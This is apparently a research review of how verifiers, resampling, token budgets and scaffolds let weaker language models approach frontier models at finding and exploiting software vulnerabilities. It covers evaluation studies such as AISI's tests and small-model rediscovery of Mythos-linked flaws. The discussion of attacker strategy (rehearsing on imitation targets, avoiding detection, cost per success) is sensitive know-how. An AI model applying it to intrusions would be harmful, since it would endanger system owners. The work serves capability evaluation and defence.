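Checking an answer a second time helps only to the extent that the second judge makes different mistakes from the first. Iyengar studied eight language models acting as judges of mathematics answers, and a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of them.

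### The resampling ceiling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that such errors cap what a weak model can achieve by trying again, which they call resampling. If a system has to submit one answer, its chance of being right can be no higher than the share of accepted answers that are right. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers. Its chance of submitting a right answer is that share multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer.

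If 1% of candidates are valid and the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of invalid ones, ten attempts give a 7.7% chance of submitting a right answer, compared with 9.6% with a perfect verifier. With a hundred attempts, the chance is 17% with the imperfect verifier and 63% with the perfect one. With a thousand, it is still 17% with the imperfect verifier but almost 100% with the perfect one. A trial with few attempts can therefore make a flawed verifier look nearly as good as a perfect one.

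So if a strong model's single attempts are right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model can never catch up, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which answers were correct. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted answers that were wrong, and several models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

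Iyengar's result appears to be the opposite of Stroebl and colleagues', but the two papers measure different things. Iyengar reports the share of wrong answers that pass the tests, which on the HumanEval tasks was 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. He describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but they measured how many of the passing answers were wrong. A strong model's rare mistakes may be subtle enough to pass the tests, yet most of its passing answers are right because it makes so few mistakes. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass, 97% of its passing answers are right. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong answers pass, 88% are right.

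Stroebl and colleagues also considered cases where a wrong answer does harm, as when a programmer installs code with a hidden bug. When accepting a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right answer did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. If the harm is great enough, the best number is zero.

The reason is that repeated failure is evidence that the task is hard. In their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and the model gets these right 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it gets those right 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. If it accepts the first attempt, the answer has an 84% chance of being right. If it rejects the first and accepts the second, the task is probably hard, and the chance falls to 58%. If it rejects the first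 two and accepts the third, the chance is 42%.

The experiments covered only short programming tasks with human-written tests, and the best number of attempts varied considerably between models for reasons that Stroebl and colleagues could not identify. They say that the ceiling applies in any field where the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. They are right, but the height of the ceiling depends on how often that happens, and an attacker would be limited by a ceiling of 17% but hardly affected by one of 99%.

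Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) cite the ceiling in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* and try to raise it by combining many unreliable judges into a better one. On reasoning and mathematics tasks, this brought Llama 3.3 70B to an average of 87.7%, about the level of OpenAI's more advanced o3-mini at 86.7%. The result shows that a better verifier can partly make up for a weaker model. But their system still missed some of the right answers that the model had generated. Brown and colleagues had found a much larger gap between generating right answers and selecting them with simpler methods. On one set of mathematics problems, 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct included a right answer 98% of the time, but the methods they tried for picking one answer were right only about 41% of the time.

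Whether the ceiling limits weak models in cybersecurity depends mostly on the kind of check. Stroebl also co-led the paper by Wei and colleagues, which treats security as the exception because its verifiers are supposedly perfect. If the check is whether an exploit retrieves a secret string, false acceptances should be rare and the ceiling close to 100%. If one language model reads code and a second judges whether the reported flaw is real, false acceptances are likely to be much more common, and a weak model could produce mostly false reports however long it runs.

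### When a failed attempt has consequences

The calculations above all assume an environment that can be reset, where a failed attempt uses up only time and money. On a live system, a failure can also reduce the attacker's remaining chances.

If an account locks after five failures, the attacker gets at most five attempts (k = 5) regardless of computing power, and a 2% chance of success on each attempt gives a total chance of less than 10%. Wei and colleagues measure pass@1 (k = 1) for cases where an attacker gets only one try.

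Many real cases lie in between, because a failure may or may not attract attention. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the search for good. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, ends the search with probability (1 − p)d, or leaves the attacker free to try again. With no other limit on attempts, the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

This formula has the same form as the one for verifier errors, with detection in place of false acceptance. When each attempt has a p = 2% chance of success, the chance of eventual success is 67% if one failure in a hundred ends the search, 17% if one in ten does and 2% if every failure does. A defender who has seen several failures may become more watchful, which would lower the chance of success.

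The quality of the model matters much more when a failed attempt can end the search. Compare a weak model that succeeds on 2% of attempts with a strong one that succeeds on 40%. With a perfect verifier and a hundred attempts, none of which can end the search by failing, the weak model succeeds 87% of the time and the strong one almost 100%. If each failure has a one in ten chance of ending the search, the figures are 17% and 87%. To nearly match a strong model, a weak one therefore needs an environment that can be reset as well as a good verifier.

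Heelan, whose own experiment had agents build exploits on a private copy of the target, makes a similar distinction. An agent can search for an exploit offline and use it afterwards. But getting into a network, moving between its machines, keeping access and copying data out all require some searching in the real environment, where one wrong action can expose the whole operation. He says his experiment provides less information about those tasks. He compares them to the work of engineers who keep large online services running, because an agent doing that job can't try things at random either without risking deleting a live database. He would take the successful sale of agents that do this engineering work with general-purpose models as a sign that the same models could automate more of an intrusion.

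Attackers can do some of the search offline by rehearsing. Wei and colleagues note that an attacker might gather information about a target, build an imitation and improve the agent there before the one real attempt. The attacker can reset the imitation, so many attempts and a good verifier help again. How much they help in the real attempt depends on how closely the imitation matches the target, and the attacker may discover a difference only when that attempt fails.

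## Experiments that keep the model and change the system around it

In theory, a model that usually fails can do well if it has many attempts and a good way to check them. Researchers test whether this happens with real models on security tasks by keeping the model fixed and changing the system around it.

In an early example, Project Naptime (2024), researchers on Google's Project Zero team changed the test setup for an existing security benchmark, and language models' scores rose sharply. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports that the team gave a model a debugger, a code browser and a way to run programs. This line of work later led to the discovery of a memory flaw in the database software SQLite that extensive fuzzing had missed. The higher scores showed that the earlier setup had understated the models' abilities. But running programs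 gives a model new information as well as a way to check its guesses, so the scores could not show how much the checking contributed.

### One open-weight model on a $36 budget

Wei and colleagues measured how much a small budget could improve a modest model's performance. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, inside an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag tasks. The system could learn only from its own runs and from whether it had captured the flag, so no improvement could have come from a human expert or a stronger model.

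The researchers tried five changes: more attempts, longer attempts, revised prompts, further training of the model on its own successes, and revised workflows in the scaffold. They tested more attempts and longer attempts on three benchmarks: InterCode CTF, drawn from a contest for high-school students; NYU CTF, with 200 tasks from a university competition; and Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks. Scores rose on all three, but by less with each increase. Longer attempts helped little when the agent got stuck repeating the same command.

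The best-known result comes from InterCode CTF, the only benchmark on which they tried all five changes. They removed ten tasks that the agent could not solve because of missing files, dead servers or images it could not read, then used 54 others for development and 36 for the test. With a single attempt of up to 20 rounds of interaction, the original agent solved 58% of the test tasks on average. The researchers then allowed eight hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for less than $36 in rental costs. The score rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to at least 81%, or about 29 tasks instead of 21. Revising the prompt after each failure worked best, ahead of simply trying again.

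That gain applies to a resettable target. The improved system succeeded on a task if any of its attempts worked, while the 58% baseline is a single-attempt score. Eight hours allowed up to 33 attempts at each task with the original prompt, or up to 15 with revised prompts. Some of the gain would therefore have appeared even if individual attempts had not improved.

The comparison is still relevant to an attacker who can copy the target and test each attempt. Without a verifier, an attacker who made 33 attempts and picked one at random would on average score no higher than with a single attempt. The gain from plain repetition therefore reflects the attempts and the verifier together. The experiment cannot separate their effects because no system had the budget without the verifier.

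An attacker who gets only one try at the real target has fewer options. Lengthening that attempt stopped helping at 40 rounds. Further training, including collecting examples and testing the result, used 7.1 of the eight hours. Wei and colleagues conclude that on a small computing budget, the main risk comes from changes that usually require a resettable target.

The model improved on the test tasks after training on only 33 of its own successful runs. However, longer training made its attempts more alike, which lowered its score when it was allowed many attempts. This is consistent with repeated attempts being useful only if they vary.

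The test had only 36 tasks, so each accounts for nearly three percentage points. The confidence intervals cover variation between runs but not the choice of tasks, so they give little indication of how large the gain would be on other high-school puzzles, let alone on commercial software. The result supports the idea that a better system improves a modest model, but Wei and colleagues did not apply the same changes to a stronger model, so parity with a frontier model remains untested.

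### Larger token budgets

A simpler change is to let a model work for longer. Evaluators usually set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) the model may read and write during an attempt. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, an AI security company, published evidence that the usual limits stop recent models too early.

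AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that AISI and Irregular each ran on frontier models released before and during November 2025, using some of their own private security tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's scaffold condensed the record of earlier work so that a long attempt could continue within the model's limited working memory, and Irregular did something similar.

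Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady improvement required exponentially more tokens. Newer models kept improving at large budgets, while older ones gained less.

Individual attempts were fairly cheap. At AISI's limit, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's average cost was under $1 for easier tasks and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, although a few approached $100. Evaluations become expensive when evaluators repeat such attempts over many tasks. AISI cautions that the samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it could not exactly separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

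The same pattern appears in simulated networks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Improvements in the models made a larger difference. On a corporate network with 32 steps, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while the much newer Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Even with a 59% gain from the larger budget, GPT-4o would have completed fewer than three.

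Later models have finished this network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts.

In the same report, AISI explains that it also publishes results from a much smaller budget so that it can compare models released at different times. For these tests, it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task and gives it a simple scaffold. From the scores, AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do, but it keeps the cap because recent models succeed so often without it that AISI cannot calculate their horizons.

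AISI's mid-2026 study *More compute, more capability* used a statistical fit to estimate time horizons at larger token budgets. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The second figure is rough because the task suite, as AISI described it in the earlier report, had only six tasks that took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours.

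Horizons depend so heavily on the budget because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed cap therefore stops work on the longest tasks first, and an evaluator may mistake a lack of budget for a lack of ability. Progress also looked faster with a larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

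These studies don't show what a better verifier would add. In AISI's security tests, the agents learned whether they had completed the task, whatever the budget, so the results show how much more a model can do with extra time when it already has a reliable check.

### Feedback with everything else fixed

In the mid-2026 study, extra tokens did not help on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations graded against criteria written by doctors. Every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

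This explanation can be tested, at least outside security. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six frontier models on HealthBench and four other benchmarks. A model could submit an answer, revise it and submit again, up to 999 times. In one version of the test, the model was told after each submission whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, its score. In the other, it was told only that the answer had been saved. Both versions used the same scaffold and token limit.

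The table shows how many percentage points the models gained between their first submission and the best result they reached.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge questions | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 8.4 | 12.4 |
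| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 12.7 | 15.7 |

Feedback nearly tripled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam and increased eventual success on SWE-Bench Pro by a smaller amount. On the other three benchmarks, gains were also larger with feedback, but the effect on success was not statistically significant. These results support the claim that feedback helps, but the size of the benefit depends on the task.

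The tools available to the models may explain part of the variation. On the software, command-line and mathematics tasks, the models could run code to check some of their work without being told whether an answer was right. They had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so the feedback could help more.

But the models had no tools on HealthBench either, and feedback did little to help them use a larger budget there. Raising the limit from the usual 16,000 tokens to 10 million added about half a point with feedback and a tenth of a point without it. If the models had lacked only a way to check their answers, giving them a score should have helped more. McFadyen and colleagues suggest several other possible causes, including gaps in the models' knowledge, a scaffold poorly suited to the task, and limits of the AI judge that graded the answers.

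The experiment probably understates the value of a verifier, because the evaluators credited a model with success if any of its submissions was right, even in the version without feedback. A user without a verifier would not know which submission to use. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in that version, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

### Removing the check in security tasks

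Similar experiments on security tasks have so far removed more than the check, or have tested a check that was itself unreliable.

*Co-RedTeam* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents cooperate to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Removing the feedback from running code cut the agents' success rate on Cybench from 59.1% to 17.5%. On CyberGym, where an agent must trigger a known flaw, the rate fell from 31.5% to 14.3%. Without this feedback, the agents lose a check on whether their attacks worked, but they also lose a way to explore the target and correct their mistakes. The drop of about 42 percentage points on Cybench is therefore more likely an upper limit on the check's contribution than an estimate of it.

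*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) tested an agent with and without a checking stage, leaving its tools in place. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 5, looked for flaws in a deliberately vulnerable training website and reported what it found. In half of the 20 runs, a second AI model checked each finding against the recorded evidence before it went into the report. Moutesidis set the design and statistical tests before the first run.

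In the median run with the reviewer, 47% of the reported findings were right, compared with 35% without it. The agent found 25% of the website's listed flaws with the reviewer and 20% without it, which is not a significant difference. One would expect this from a reviewer that filters the report at the end, because it can remove wrong findings but gives the agent no extra attempts to find new flaws.

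The reviewer was also a weak filter. In a follow-up with 40 runs on two training targets, the full checking stage kept 94% of the true findings but removed only 23% of the false ones. That may be useful when a third of the findings are already right. If only 1% of a model's candidates were right, filtering with the same error rates would raise that share to about 1.2%. Moutesidis relied on another AI model from the same family to grade the findings, and a planned human check had not yet happened.

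A model that reviews its own work can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde asked 24 combinations of model and scaffold to search a production codebase for undisclosed flaws, then review their own findings. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, and a later review judged 680 of those reports to be correct. Many were duplicates of findings that the models had kept, so self-review lost about one confirmed finding in ten. Someone who wants a shorter list can tolerate that loss, but it shows that self-review is a poor substitute for a mechanical check.

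A cleaner experiment would keep the agent's tools and budget the same and remove only the mechanical check, such as the comparison that confirms a flag. None of these three studies does this, so they don't measure how much of a security agent's success comes from the verifier alone. They do show that agents depend heavily on seeing the results of their actions, and that an AI reviewer can make a report somewhat more accurate.

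### Cost per success

Success rates alone do not show whether a cheap, unreliable model is worth using. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c/p. A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time costs $5 per success, while one that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $20.

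The measure also shows when a larger token budget stops being worthwhile. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so the cost per success is high. The cost falls as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their harder tasks.

Two studies from 2026 got very different results with the same open-weight model, GLM-5. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long software-security tasks, open-weight models cost the least per task but the most per success, because they solved fewer than 4% of the tasks. GLM-5 cost more than $450 for each task it solved on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, cost about $19 per success, though that figure covers all the targets, not just V8.

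*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) compared models within a single system that finds and exploits flaws in Java programs. GLM-5 exploited 35 of 54 vulnerabilities at about $11 each, while three flagship models exploited between 37 and 41 at $66 to $74 each.

GLM-5's low price was an advantage only when it succeeded often enough to make up for the cost of its failed attempts. The Java system may have handled parts of the work that GLM-5 failed at on *SEC-bench Pro*, or the Java tasks may have been easier. A study would have to run both systems on the same tasks to distinguish these explanations.

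A model can also have a low cost per success but find few bugs. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), a DeepSeek model had the lowest cost per distinct bug, $11, but found only 19 bugs, while the strongest model, Sol, found 116. Someone who needs only one flaw may care mainly about the price, but a defender who wants to fix as many as possible also has to consider the flaws that the cheap model missed.

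Repeated runs sometimes close that gap. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) gave several models the same 8,115 candidates to check in Pillow, a Python image library. Ten runs of GPT-5-mini together covered 97–99% of the stronger models' findings. Each run cost $161, so the ten cost about $1,610, compared with $900 for the single run of GPT-5.5. Five runs would have cost about $805. The paper concludes that several small-model runs give better coverage than one frontier run for the same money.

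This supports the parity claim, but only on a narrow task. The system had already selected the candidates, so the small model did not have to decide where in the library to look. The stronger models had only one run each, and coverage measures agreement with the stronger models' findings, which may be wrong.

Cost per success has a related weakness, since it normally includes computing costs but not the time people spend rejecting false reports. The cost of that time may be small with a mechanical check, but it could exceed the price of the model if an AI reviewer lets through most false findings.

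### Which models gain the most

A better system narrows the gap between weaker and stronger models if the weaker models gain more from it. Whether they do depends on what the system adds.

Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a bare prompt with a setup that added more detailed instructions and a map of how the parts of the code connect. With the additions, the total of confirmed security flaws, weighted by severity, rose by 86% for Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model, and by 36% for GLM-5.1, a mid-range one. It rose by 20% for the low-cost Composer-2.5 and by only 2% for the frontier model GPT-5.5. Gemma still found far fewer confirmed flaws than GPT-5.5. Its average rose from 13 to 25.5, while GPT-5.5 found 80 with either setup.

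Each average covers only two runs, and a model's results with the bare prompt could differ by a third between runs. The change also added the detailed instructions and the map together. Compared with the detailed instructions alone, the map raised the number of confirmed flaws only for Gemma. GLM-5.1 did much worse with the map, so more assistance in the scaffold does not always improve results.

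Strong models can also appear to gain little because a test leaves them little room to improve. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compared scaffolds on a mid-capability model for this reason. A frontier model would have solved nearly all the easier tasks with any scaffold, which would have hidden the differences between scaffolds.

A wider comparison by Galea Curmi and Wilde gives more support to parity. Given the same detailed instructions, Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, found an average of 96 confirmed flaws at $0.37 each, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more expensive frontier model, found 95 at $0.87 each. This is a strong result for a small model on real code with undisclosed flaws, but it comes from one codebase and covers finding flaws, not building exploits. The researchers also did not test Qwen 3.8 without the scaffold, so the model may simply be very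 good at this task. Gemma, which is slightly larger, found only 21 flaws under the same conditions.

Some of a scaffold's benefit may come from a stronger model. In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) kept each model and its tools fixed and changed only a written audit procedure. They tested the agents on 371 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that they had not used to develop the procedures. With a procedure developed by the stronger GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6-27B identified 6.5% of the vulnerabilities, up from 2.4%. Another small Qwen model went from 1.1% to 4.6%.

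GLM-5.1 itself went from 9.7% to 11.3% with that procedure, so the small models gained more but still scored lower. GPT-5.4, a frontier model, rose from 1.6% to 6.2% with a procedure of its own, which suggests that stronger models can also benefit from better instructions when they do badly without them. The Qwen models' procedure contained expertise from a more capable model, so we can't attribute all of their gain to what a small model can do alone.

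AISI found in both of its budget studies that larger token budgets tend to favour newer models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models achieved more at large budgets mainly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably. The newer models used fewer tokens for the same work on only some benchmarks. These findings count against the parity claim. A verifier can detect that a weak model has failed, but the model still has to find a better approach, and many more tokens may not be enough for that.

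The result is less clear when the token budget is split across many separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as successful if any was right. On all five benchmarks outside security, newer models gained less from the split than older ones, and some did better with one long attempt.

Generate-and-verify in its basic form consists of separate attempts followed by a check, so these results could mean that weaker models stand to gain from it. However, all six models were at or near the frontier when they came out, and none was small. The newer ones also succeeded more often to begin with, which left less room for extra attempts to help. The results therefore don't show that a small model would catch up on security tasks.

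The comparison between models therefore depends on the token limit as well as the check. In AISI's security tests, where every agent learned whether it had succeeded, the gap between older and newer models widened as the limit rose. Comparing them only at 2.5 million tokens makes the older models look closer to the frontier than they are at 50 million.

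## Tests of small models on vulnerabilities found by stronger ones

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its examples included flaws in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD that were 17 and 27 years old, respectively. Several groups soon tested whether small models could find the same flaws. If they can, restricting the strongest model protects software less than it seems to.

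The two companies at the centre of the dispute sell security products. AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs flaws using models from several developers, so it benefits if customers think the system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells code-scanning software that picks out places for an AI model to examine, so it benefits if customers think models search poorly by themselves. Both published detailed results, which makes their claims easier to check.

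### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports tests that AISLE, the company he founded, published within two days of the announcement. AISLE extracted the flawed function from FreeBSD and gave it to eight inexpensive models with a note on where the function's data came from. Each model got a single request and no tools. All eight flagged the flaw, a buffer overflow, in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The smallest model, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

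The OpenBSD flaw is an arithmetic error in networking code, and it is much harder to spot. AISLE gave the eight answers grades from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model that uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, explained the whole flaw, and Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B, which had described the overflow correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust. The grades are based on one answer per model, so some of the ranking may be luck. AISLE's prompt also suggested the kind of arithmetic to consider.

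In a third test, AISLE used a short piece of harmless code that looks as if it has a common database flaw. Several small models recognised it as safe when many larger ones did not. This is limited evidence, because AISLE first ran the test in May 2025 and two newer Claude models now pass it. Fort also thinks the code was almost certainly in the training data of large models.

Fort concludes that skill in security doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size or price. He argues that many cheap models examining all of the code will find more flaws than one brilliant model that must guess where to look. But these tests did not include searching for the relevant code. One reader in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's task to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort acknowledges that the tests give an upper limit on how the models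 would do when scanning a full codebase, although he expects a well-designed scaffold to isolate the relevant code by itself.

### False alarms on repaired code

A model that called every function flawed would also have scored eight out of eight on the overflow. After AISLE published its results, a reader gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six models three times on each version. All 18 runs on the flawed code reported a vulnerability, but so did 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right about the repaired code in all three runs, and three of the six models were wrong about it every time.

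Those three models gave the same verdict whether or not the flaw was there, so the verdict alone was useless to a user. Their explanations were more informative. They described the real overflow in the flawed code, while their usual argument against the repaired code depended on a mistake about the type of number involved. But a user has to know the code well to notice that mistake.

If one function in a thousand contained a flaw, then at the rates AISLE measured, the models would flag 666 sound functions for each flawed one. The figure for ordinary code may be much lower, because a repaired function looks almost exactly like the flawed version. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports a similar problem in a system that combines several AI models. On a standard set of test programs, the system caught all 132 flawed samples,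 but its false-alarm rate for one type of arithmetic error was 90%. It flagged one function that already contained the necessary check, because the risky calculation was still there.

Epoch AI judges that Mythos Preview's lead over earlier models in vulnerability discovery probably lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, rather than in the number of flaws it can find. Nobody can yet compare the models' false alarm rates directly because, as Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out, the rate for Mythos's unfiltered output is unknown.

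### From single functions to whole files

A week after the announcement, AISLE tried scanning whole files. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a deliberately simple scanner in which a cheap model summarises each file, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times. The scanner never runs the code.

AISLE gave six models the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file, with no hint about the overflow. The models found the overflow in 13 of 18 runs, and each model found it at least once in three runs. On the repaired file, only one of 18 runs still reported the flaw. Repeated AI review seems able to remove a persistent false alarm, although this count excludes any other false findings in the file.

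The scanner's instructions focused on memory errors in C and C++, such as this overflow. Fort reports no result for the subtler OpenBSD flaw. He also says the scanner reliably found only a handful of the 15 flaws AISLE had earlier discovered in the encryption library OpenSSL.

AISLE then ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The model was GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest and cheapest in OpenAI's range. Hundreds of findings remained after the AI review. AISLE used coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, and reported several bugs to FreeBSD's developers, who have confirmed some of them. One report concerned a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity was still undecided when Fort wrote.

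Fort's results are good evidence that a small model can find undisclosed flaws without anyone pointing it to the right function. Model fees for all the experiments came to under $100, not counting the time people spent on the findings. The coding assistants may have used much stronger models, and Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 findings were right.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) appeared three days later. Semgrep tested three frontier models and two that it describes as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the test did not cover models as small as AISLE's smallest. For each flaw, Semgrep gave each model the whole file eight times with a plain request to find the vulnerability. It then repeated the test with only the flawed function.

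The table shows the number of runs, out of eight, in which the model's main finding was about the right function. For the OpenBSD flaw, a run counted only if the answer also included at least one of the three parts of a full explanation.

| Model | FreeBSD overflow, whole file | FreeBSD overflow, function alone | OpenBSD flaw, whole file | OpenBSD flaw, function alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
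| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

These are Semgrep's run-by-run results. Its written summary disagrees with them about DeepSeek R1, which it gives no successes on the isolated overflow.

Narrowing the scope to a single function raised the total from 2 to 35 of 40 runs for the overflow, and from 1 to 32 for the OpenBSD flaw. The higher totals overstate the models' ability, because a model that sees one function can hardly name the wrong one. Full explanations of the OpenBSD flaw remained rare. Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus each gave one. DeepSeek R1 mentioned all three parts of the flaw in two answers, but concluded in at least one of them that the code was safe.

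The whole-file totals, however, may understate what the models found. Opus 4.6 reached the function with the overflow in seven of eight runs, but only after reporting a different problem. Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the flawed OpenBSD function in all eight runs, usually as a secondary finding. A user who read every finding would have seen these.

Semgrep's headline claim that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints" is too strong for the overflow. Semgrep reports that all three frontier models identified the nature of that bug when given only the function and the plain request. The claim is fairer for the OpenBSD flaw. Semgrep did not run the models on repaired code in this test, and asking a model to find "the" vulnerability implies that there is one.

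An academic test in May gave less encouraging results than AISLE's. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos, along with tools for reading and searching the code. They compared the findings with the public fixes by hand, and only six of 54 attempts matched. GPT-5.5 produced five of the matches. The sixth came from a Claude model that the paper calls Opus 4.7 but lists under the identifier of the much older Opus 4. Kimi K2 produced the most candidate findings, 21, but none was the target flaw.

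In most failures, the model committed early to a different plausible problem in the same file. Some of those problems may be real, so the six matches don't measure how many real flaws the models found. Three attempts per task are also too few to detect a low success rate, as David and Gervais acknowledge.

### How much being told where to look explains

Kimi K2 flagged the FreeBSD overflow in every run when AISLE supplied the function, but in none of three runs when David and Gervais supplied the files. The tests also used different prompts and scoring, so the whole difference can't be attributed to showing the model where to look. Semgrep's comparison isolates that effect better because it kept the models and the basic request the same. For the overflow, showing models where to look accounts for most of the gap between AISLE's first results and Semgrep's whole-file results. For the OpenBSD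 flaw, it usually helped them find part of the explanation, but they needed a hint or better reasoning for the rest.

A scaffold can provide some of this help without being given the answer, by having a model examine a file piece by piece. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test of this by Vidoc Security, a third company that sells security software. Vidoc had GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 divide each file into parts, then ran a separate agent on every part. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, though it had missed the flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 missed it three times. Both models found the overflow every time, but they only partly identified the flaws in two other programs.

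Searching a file in parts requires more attempts, each of which can raise a false alarm. The models divided the FreeBSD file into 42 parts, and the overflow was in one of them. Vidoc reports whether each run found the known flaw, but not how many false alarms came from the other parts.

PentesterLab (2026) reports a similar result for an unpublished flaw. A model running on local hardware found it every time with a simple scaffold that went through the code file by file, while frontier models found it inconsistently. The models could not have learned about this flaw from a public report, as they might have in any test of known CVEs. But the result covers only one flaw, and the account is second-hand.

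Conventional software can also choose which places to examine. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) compares the company's own product with a carefully written prompt on the company's own test set, using Claude Opus 4.8 for both. The prompt alone found 12.6% of the known flaws. The product, which lists the relevant places in the code and sends the model to them one at a time, found 43.5%. About 70% of the reported findings were correct in both cases, and the cost per real flaw was $0.77 with the prompt and $0.62 with the product. The product also selects context and filters findings, but Semgrep considers the choice of places the most important difference.

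Telling a model imprecisely where a vulnerability is can be worse than not telling it at all. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) tested models on repairing vulnerabilities rather than finding them. The three best models repaired an average of 46.3 vulnerabilities without being told the location, 54.3 with the exact location and 42.7 with an imprecise one.

A narrow scope can also remove evidence that the model needs. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) gives examples of real flaws that nobody could confirm without seeing code outside the function. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) traced the causes of 5,896 false alarms from tools that scan whole projects. About 15% arose because the tool had followed only part of a chain of functions. Isolating code therefore helps most with flaws like the FreeBSD overflow, where nearly all the evidence is in one place.

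### Missing permission checks

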